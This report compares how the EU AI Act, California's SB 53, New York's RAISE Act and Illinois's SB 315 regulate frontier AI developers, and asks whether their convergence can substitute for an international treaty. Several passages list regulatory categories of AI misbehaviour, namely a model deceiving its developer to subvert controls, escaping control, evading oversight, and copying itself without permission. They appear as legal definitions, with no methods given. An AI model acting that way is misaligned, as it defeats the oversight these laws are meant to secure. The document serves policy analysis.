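# Whether converging national frontier AI rules can stand in for an international treaty

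## What is the claim, and what does a treaty do that a national law does not?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, and since 2024 a few legislatures have begun to regulate those companies. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. All four laws require developers of very large models to assess the severe risks those models might pose and take steps to reduce them. The American laws also require developers to set out how they will do this in a document called a safety framework. In the EU, the framework requirement is in a Code of Practice, which companies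 can choose to follow to meet their duties under the Act.

This resemblance arose without any agreement between governments. It is usually called convergence, which means that separate jurisdictions adopt similar rules although nothing obliges them to. States can also get similar rules through a treaty, a written agreement that binds them under international law. A state that breaks a treaty therefore wrongs the other parties as well as its own citizens.

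The strongest argument that converging national laws can stand in for a treaty starts with how few companies can train a frontier model. Nearly all of them operate in California or want customers in Europe, so they cannot ignore the laws there. Those laws impose similar enough duties that one internal compliance system can satisfy all of them. One system costs less than several, so a company will apply it everywhere, including in countries with no AI law. On this argument, common minimum rules already exist worldwide, and no government had to negotiate them.

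### Who comes close to saying it

The closest published version of this claim is *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They compared nine texts, up to June 2026, and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They describe these together as "an emerging global baseline for responsible frontier AI oversight".

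The baseline is real, but it covers procedure and is mostly transatlantic, so "global" overstates its reach. Six of the nine texts are bills from US states, one of which California's governor vetoed and two of which had not passed. The other three are the EU's Code, a set of voluntary pledges that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The sample contains nothing from China, and Caroli and Mehta note the absence of the Global South. They also call the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and describe the US and the EU as "fundamentally distant" on which models and risks the rules should cover.

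Other analysts who come near the claim write mainly about the United States. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote of the two laws' "overwhelming convergence" and pointed out that New York copied much of California's text. Their concern is preemption, the power of US federal law to displace state law on the same subject. Supporters of preemption had warned of fifty clashing state regimes, but this had not happened for frontier models. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* also considers other countries and calls SB 53 "a template capable of shaping federal and international approaches", because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state.

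*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) makes the boldest version of the claim. It argues that California, New York and Illinois have built "a coherent compliance regime" comparable to the EU's, and that many frontier developers will probably meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. The prediction about developers may well be right, but it rests on an analogy with privacy rules rather than on observations of AI companies.

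None of these four analyses argues that a treaty is unnecessary. Three don't address the question, and CSIS goes no further than seeing "a path forward on international harmonization" in the convergence. The claim that governments need no agreement because their laws are similar therefore goes beyond what any of the four argues.

Accepting converging national rules in place of a treaty is understandable, because the alternative for now may be to wait for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only after one.

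### Who rejects it, and who rejects treaties

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is the best-known statement of the opposite view. It says an international agreement is "necessary for preventing universally unacceptable risks" and that governments should reach one by the end of 2026. The more than 300 prominent signatories include two lawmakers who championed the converging laws and still want an international agreement. Scott Wiener, a state senator, was SB 53's main proponent, and Brando Benifei helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as co-rapporteur.

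*International Governance*, a chapter in a textbook published by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), asks whether countries can simply regulate AI within their own borders and answers "no, not effectively", for three reasons. No country has a monopoly on AI development, so a developer in a country with lax rules can build something that endangers everyone. The harms cross borders. And a country that fears falling behind will hesitate to impose strict rules alone, which produces a race to the bottom. CeSIA also runs the Call, together with the non-profit The Future Society, so the textbook and the Call are not really independent sources.

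The first two reasons weaken the claim only if some capable developer can do without the European and Californian markets, which is a question of fact. The third holds only in a weaker form, because several legislatures did act alone, though competition may still have led them to soften their rules. (Parts of the chapter were written before they acted, since it describes a UN report due in mid-2024 as work in progress.) California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024, and New York dropped a ban on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury before the RAISE Act became law. CSIS attributes retreats of this kind to industry opposition and a worry about burdensome rules. That is not quite the same as fear of foreign rivals, though companies facing foreign rivals have an obvious reason to oppose such rules.

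The US administration rejects international control of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly on September 22, 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Associated Press, 2026). Three months earlier, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged other countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The administration also opposes the converging laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

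Others want international oversight. About twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body the day before Trump spoke (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Even the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

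While the United States refuses to join a treaty, no treaty can bind the country where many of the leading developers work, whereas California's law already applies to those developers. A defender of convergence can therefore argue that it only has to be better than no agreement at all. That is a much easier test than doing a treaty's job, and passing it is little evidence that convergence could do that job.

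### Compute thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines

People in this debate use three terms for a "limit", and they mean very different things.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. It is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that. Exceeding a threshold is legal, but it brings the developer under the law.

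Even this simple device is a problem for the strong claim. Brookings reports that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that current training runs fall several orders of magnitude short of it. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates, counted three models above it in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The CSIS count is more credible because it names the models. On that count, the strictest American duties would have applied to only two companies, xAI and OpenAI, which is far from every leading developer. The count relies on outside estimates, and coverage is probably wider now because developers have released stronger models since.

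A risk threshold is the level of danger above which a developer or a law treats a model as unacceptable without further safeguards. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's policy as an example. If a model passes a "critical" level of skill at cyberattack, the company undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, and then it may carry on. Engineering alone cannot settle where to set the level. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Extreme risks from AI*, a notice for a webinar for legislators, calls the limit of acceptable risk "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept".

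A red line has no such qualifier. It prohibits an AI use or behaviour that its supporters consider unacceptable in any circumstances. The post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which supporters of the Call published on the OECD's AI policy site in September 2025 (the opinions are theirs, not the OECD's), distinguishes the two kinds. A red line on uses restricts people. For example, nobody may use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the system could do it. A red line on behaviours restricts the system's design. For example, the system must refuse to help make a biological weapon, whoever asks and however cleverly, and the developer must show before release that it does.

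The Global Call defines red lines as limits "agreed upon internationally". A critic on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, disputed that a red line needs international agreement. If the United States passed a statute with broad restrictions on AI development, the critic argued, no signatory would deny that it was a red line, and if a domestic statute counts, "red lines" is just another name for laws about AI. A defender of the campaign replied that the Call asks for two things a Californian law does not supply, namely an agreement between countries and hard prohibitions instead of a duty to run some evaluations.

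The critic is right about the term "red line". The campaign's own FAQ lists the practices banned by the EU AI Act as red lines that already exist, and the OECD-site post does the same with several American state laws, including RAISE. The defender is right that a prohibition and an international agreement are both worth having, but an absolute prohibition can be purely domestic, and an international agreement can contain no prohibitions at all. It makes more sense to call the prohibition a red line whoever enacts it, and then to ask what agreement between states would add. American frontier law has moved away from the critic's imaginary statute, since the version of the RAISE Act available when the post was written still contained the deployment ban that New York later removed.

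The critic also complained that most of the Call's examples have no clear point at which they are crossed. The post partly concedes this, treating a ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission as fairly easy to define but a ban on "power-seeking" as hard, since a system that gathers resources for a harmless task might qualify. The defender answered that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also lack a natural cut-off, so they pick a tolerable probability of catastrophe and enforce it. That is a reasonable answer, but such a limit is a risk threshold, and the campaign often conflates bans with risk thresholds, which makes it harder to tell which one it wants governments to sign.

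### Six jobs for a treaty

A treaty would add to national laws, not replace them. Under the Global Call's plan, states would still write the rules into domestic law, license advanced AI systems and punish violations, while an international technical body checked compliance. This extra layer might do six things that matching domestic laws do not.

1. Common content. The parties sign one text with one set of definitions. Domestic laws can agree on procedure and still differ on which models and which harms they cover.
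2. Obligations between states. If a party stops enforcing the rules, the others have a legal complaint. If California repeals SB 53, France has none.
3. Coverage of those who would stay out. A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join, so this works by inducement. CeSIA describes a scheme for certifying whole jurisdictions, with market access as the reward for taking part.
4. Assurance that others comply. In CeSIA's account of regulatory agreements, countries develop AI safely and prove to each other that they are doing so. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer reports safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which owes no foreign government a copy.
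5. Durability. A legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote, and a higher one can override it. The draft federal AI bill that two members of Congress published in June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.
6. Limits on governments' own conduct. The frontier-model duties in the four laws fall on companies. Several of the Call's sample red lines concern things that mainly states do, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. A government can tie its own hands by statute, as the EU did when it banned social scoring, but it will be reluctant to do so in military matters unless its rivals do the same.

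In practice, treaties often do these jobs badly, including some that campaigners list as successes. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons both went ahead without the largest military powers, whose weapons matter most. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force 22 years later, has one, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Most treaties also let a party withdraw. There is already a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which has been open for signature since September 2024, but it is technology-neutral and sets no specific limits for frontier models.

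A new treaty would not necessarily be stricter than national laws. The Call's organisers recommend red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and CSIS uses nearly the same phrase for what the domestic laws have in common. The United States and China have also accepted a limit on their own conduct without a treaty. Their leaders reached an understanding in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

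## What do the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois have in common?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have four separate texts, where a treaty would give its parties one. The three state texts are nearly the same. California's SB 53 came first, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions word for word. The EU wrote its rules separately. They require similar work, but from more developers and on more kinds of harm.

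Published summaries disagree about when these laws start, how quickly developers must report incidents and how large the fines are. Much of the confusion comes from changes to the bills. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the state legislature, and New York reduced its fines after the governor had signed. The enacted texts settle most of these points. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text of SB 53. New York's current wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original RAISE Act, and SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

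### Dates, thresholds and fines

In early December 2026, developers owe duties under only two of the four regimes. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes. (CSIS gives January 2027, but that is the date of the first reports that California's own agencies must write.)

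Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. These moved enforcement to January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its two heaviest duties, the safety framework and the outside audit, do not apply until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

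| | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
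| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Harms covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, harm to fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
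| Definition of catastrophe | No numerical minimum | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm (Code) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
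| Outside audit | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions (Code) | Not required | Not required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Whistleblower protection | Under a general EU directive | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

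### One American text in three versions

The three state laws sort companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FLOP total includes further training of an existing model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after the original training run ends, and an outside estimate that covers only that run will miss it.

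All three state laws aim at "catastrophic risk" and define it by both scale and cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's summaries list the scale and the causes as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader. CSIS counts deaths but not injuries, which would make the definition a little narrower.

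The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If the Pentagon's lawful use of a model caused a disaster, nothing in these laws would cover it.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to address ten topics, and the three lists are almost identical. Among other things, the developer must explain the thresholds it sets for deciding that a capability is dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, whether outsiders check its assessments, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail"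 how it "handles" them. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* suggests that "handles" may call for slightly more evidence of practice, though it may make no difference.

Gluck's more important point is that neither law explicitly requires a developer to run any particular test. The American duty to assess risk is indirect. A large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces risk, and it breaks the law if it doesn't do what it described. A violation is harder to prove when the description is vague.

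When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. It must send the state, every three months or on another agreed schedule, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

The three laws also share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert its controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

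The states differ mainly in what they added to this shared core or left out of it. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery. New York also makes large developers file a statement of who owns them and pay towards the cost of supervision. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such territorial limit. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although an earlier version did.

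Illinois has the fullest set of duties of the three states. It protects whistleblowers, as California does, and sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York does (CSIS lists 15 days, but the enacted text sets 72 hours). It also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states does. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The audit covers compliance and internal controls but doesn't have to include testing the model, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

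Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main fines, and only large developers can incur them. These fines are small compared with those New York first enacted, which *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from Morrison Foerster, lists as up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. This is a fair description for the United States. The laws differ in deadlines and paperwork, but a compliance department could deal with the differences fairly easily.

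### The EU's version

The AI Act defines dangerous models differently. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate smaller models as well. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the provider's revenue is irrelevant. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Duties on technical documentation and copyright apply to general-purpose models more broadly.

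The EU AI Act's duties are broad, and the Act contains very little about how to meet them. That detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, so a safety framework is a legal requirement in California but only a commitment by signatories in Europe. European law is stricter on risk assessment, the most important subject, because Article 55 obliges providers to assess and reduce risk whatever their own documents promise.

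The Code also requires outside evaluators to examine a model, unless it closely resembles one already considered safe or the provider can't find qualified experts. This was among the Code's most contested provisions, and companies argued that it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The European evaluators examine the model itself, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules.

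The laws differ most in what counts as an incident. The EU's list includes the death of one person, serious damage to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment. If a model's bad medical advice killed a patient, the provider would have ten days to report it under the Code. None of the three states would require a report, because nobody stole the model, it didn't escape control, and one death is far below their threshold of 50.

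The Code's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The law firm Freshfields describes the EU's deadline as similar to California's 15 days, but its comparison uses the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. Freshfields still reasonably concludes that a company that already meets the EU's requirements for general-purpose models should find most of California's easy to satisfy.

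### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

CSIS reached much the same result in a wider comparison of nine texts, all of which contain its four baseline measures. Surprisingly, only Anthropic's proposal lacks security measures such as protecting model weights. Only the RAISE Act and the Seoul pledges lack whistleblower protections.

The nine differ on whether they require outside evaluation. Illinois's law requires it, as would a pending Michigan bill, and the EU's Code requires it with exceptions. The enacted Californian and New York laws only require developers to disclose whether they used it. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that preceded SB 53, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but no newer state bill contains this "kill switch".

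According to CSIS, the laws converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. Laws can differ in the actors, models, risks and size of harm they cover, and the EU's coverage is broader than the American states' on the last three. Every current American bill in the sample sets a high numerical threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, while the EU sets none.

That summary matches the statutes except on one point. Some of SB 53's duties also apply to companies below the $500 million threshold, whereas CSIS treats the law as covering only companies above it.

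### Three models and four laws

Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, its largest so far, and sells it in Europe and throughout the United States. The model is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the company must meet all four duties in Article 55 as well as the documentation and copyright duties. If it has signed the Code, it must also write a safety framework and bring in outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The maximum fine is the larger of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which here is €15 million, or more than 5% of the company's annual revenue.

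The same company has no obligations under the three American laws. Its model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the company isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP is in the top tier in all four jurisdictions. In the EU it has the same duties as the smaller company and faces a maximum fine of $60 million. In California it must publish a framework and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases the model, report on internal use every three months, report critical incidents, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. From January 2027 it must also file ownership statements in New York and Illinois and pay both states' supervision fees, and from 2028 it must hire an Illinois auditor.

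The company could meet all of these requirements with a single compliance system built around the strictest rule on each point. It would usually have to report incidents within 72 hours, but within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger and within two days when critical infrastructure fails. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.05% of the company's revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

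The awkward case is a mixture of the two. A company with $300 million in revenue might train a model of 2×10^26 FLOP, for instance because investors have given it far more money than it has yet earned from customers. This makes it a frontier developer but not a large one. Under SB 53 it must:

- publish a basic report when it releases the model, with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company;
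- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models;
- refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer that doesn't count as large doesn't have to write a framework, publish any risk assessment or report on internal use. The statute requires only large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, though the Future of Privacy Forum's summaries suggest that every frontier developer must. A smaller developer must report incidents, but SB 53's fines don't apply to it if it fails to. Its employees can sue over retaliation, so the whistleblower rules have more force against it than the reporting rules do.

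New York and Illinois copied the same two tiers, so all four parts of CSIS's baseline disappear for this company in the United States, although its model is as large as the $2 billion company's. In Europe it owes everything the richer company owes. (If a corporation with large revenues controls it, the affiliates rule pushes it back into the American top tier.)

CSIS counted about fifteen models between the EU and American thresholds in May 2026, so the strictest duties could apply to about eighteen models under the EU's law but only three under the American laws. The laws don't adjust automatically as models grow. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt one. The European Commission can bring a smaller model into the EU's top tier on its own authority.

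### Why the laws resemble one another

The American state laws are similar because New York and Illinois copied California. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it included a deployment ban that was later removed. After California enacted SB 53, Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced New York's definitions with California's, and Illinois then used the same ones. CSIS describes this as a lock-in effect, in which other bills moved quickly towards a mild version once it had become law in one state.

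SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a kill switch, safety measures before training began, yearly outside audits and reporting of safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these among the provisions that SB 53 left out. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required outside audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final bill dropped the requirement.

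Illinois complicates the lock-in argument because it started from the text of California's SB 53 and ended up with a stricter law, restoring both the audits and the 72-hour deadline. Illinois lawmakers evidently didn't think SB 53 was the most that industry would tolerate.

The American and European laws also share the idea of a compute threshold, which CSIS traces to an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above 10^26 FLOP. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois uses the same threshold. EU negotiators, who were then working on their rules for general-purpose models, took the order as a benchmark but set their threshold ten times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is now law in three states.

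CSIS also points to overlap among the people involved. Bengio supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU's Code soon after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency. He also co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, and SB 53 took many of its ideas from that report. Many of the same advocacy groups worked on the Code and the state bills, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. The companies were largely the same too, because so few can afford to build frontier models.

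Those companies had written safety frameworks before any law required them. The first section of SB 53 describes publishing a framework as something the major developers already did voluntarily, and the New York text repeats the sentence almost word for word. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024, and CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found a great deal of overlap between company frameworks and the EU's Code. On this reading, the legislators made existing industry practice compulsory for the companies that had been lax about it. That would explain why the provisions that survived are mostly ones the companies had already accepted, and why the deployment ban and the kill switch did not survive.

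CSIS concludes that this "coevolution" explains the resemblance better than the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. Its evidence is the timing and the overlap of names, and it doesn't trace clauses from one text to another. Caroli and Mehta also have a reason to play down Europe's influence, because they want Washington to build on the state laws and warn it not to see them as imported EU rules.

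The statutes still mostly support them. The American definition of catastrophe has no European model, and all three states provide for a developer to meet some or all of its duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, but not European ones. One Illinois senator did propose that. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a February bill separate from the one that became SB 315, offered developers protection from liability and would have accepted a promise to follow the EU's safety requirements as proof that they had met its publication conditions.

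The four legislatures had advisers and lobbyists in common, and the three American ones also shared a draft. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of what a government without those connections would choose than it would be if they had arrived at similar rules independently.

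## Do the laws set a common limit on how much risk is acceptable?

The laws set no common limit. The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice require the largest developers to set risk thresholds but let each developer choose its own, so two companies can follow the same rules while accepting very different levels of risk.

A complete limit on risk has to settle how bad a harm must be and how likely it may be. The American laws settle only the first, through their numerical definition of a catastrophe, and they treat any "foreseeable and material" chance of one as a catastrophic risk. Suppose one company releases a model whenever it puts that chance below 1 in 100 a year, while another insists on 1 in a million. The second company is ten thousand times stricter, yet both comply if they publish their rule and stick to it. (Companies don't usually write their thresholds this way. They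 describe what a dangerous model could do and leave the likelihood of harm to judgement.)

### Who decides in California and in the EU

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" and leaves the developer to define them in a safety framework that it must publish and follow. No official approves the framework or changes to it, and the developer can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

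The 30 days start when the developer makes the change. On the plain wording, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. However, the risk summary it must publish at release would probably reveal the change.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could say in its framework, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That is slightly unfair, since the developer has to address ten topics, but a weak answer on each would satisfy the law. The group also complains that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already on sale. That is true unless the company has promised to in its own framework. The legislature did write that safety depends on developers taking due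 care in proportion to the risks, but only in the law's opening findings, which create no duty.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further in specifying how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also justify how it uses the tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. Measure 4.2 allows the provider to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

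Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 does not require developers to stop when risk is unacceptable. But the EU rules let each provider define "acceptable". The provider must tell the EU's AI Office whether governments have any influence on its decision to proceed, and it may answer that they have none.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of risk but argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code does make such adjustments harder, because a provider must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. But it also lets providers update their frameworks, and sometimes requires them to. A company that loosened a tier would have to record the change, give reasons, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the likely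 restraint is the regulator's reaction to that record.

The AI Office could tell a company that its limit is too lax, because the tiers must be "appropriate", each model report must justify the remaining risk in detail, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. If the Office did this consistently, its decisions might create a common limit. Comparing companies would be difficult, though, because the Code accepts anything from a label such as "moderate" to a probability range multiplied by a sum in euros. Outsiders would also see little of this process. CSET notes that providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions, whereas California requires the framework itself to be public.

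### Two companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Such documents are now standard in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a published policy, among them Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR also offers a free template based mainly on the EU's Code, but warns that the template doesn't necessarily reflect its own view of a good framework (METR, 2025).

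Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for the law and another for their own policy. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI made a similar split with its new Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and summarises the company's framework under the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 requires companies to follow the legal document, and breaking the voluntary one isn't in itself a violation. But a company that misled the public about its voluntary policy could still violate the ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

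Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July 8 version) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both set a lower threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons and a higher one for new weapons. The table compares the two documents.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, searches for ways round the filters, and protection of the model's weights |
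| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards suited to the model; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, across more uses, and advice to policymakers on the worst threats |
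| OpenAI, Tier 3 | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat with no human help | The same rule as for Tier 2 |

The lower thresholds look alike, but neither specifies how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online forum post, criticized OpenAI's 2025 policy revision for leaving it unclear whether the threshold meant enabling "0.01% or 100% of novices". OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's wording leave the same question open.

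The higher thresholds differ more. A model could reach OpenAI's Tier 3 by helping one expert develop a dangerous new agent. To reach Anthropic's threshold, a model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the resulting weapon must be capable of causing an event at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic measures the model's help against what would be possible with only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore easily cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's.

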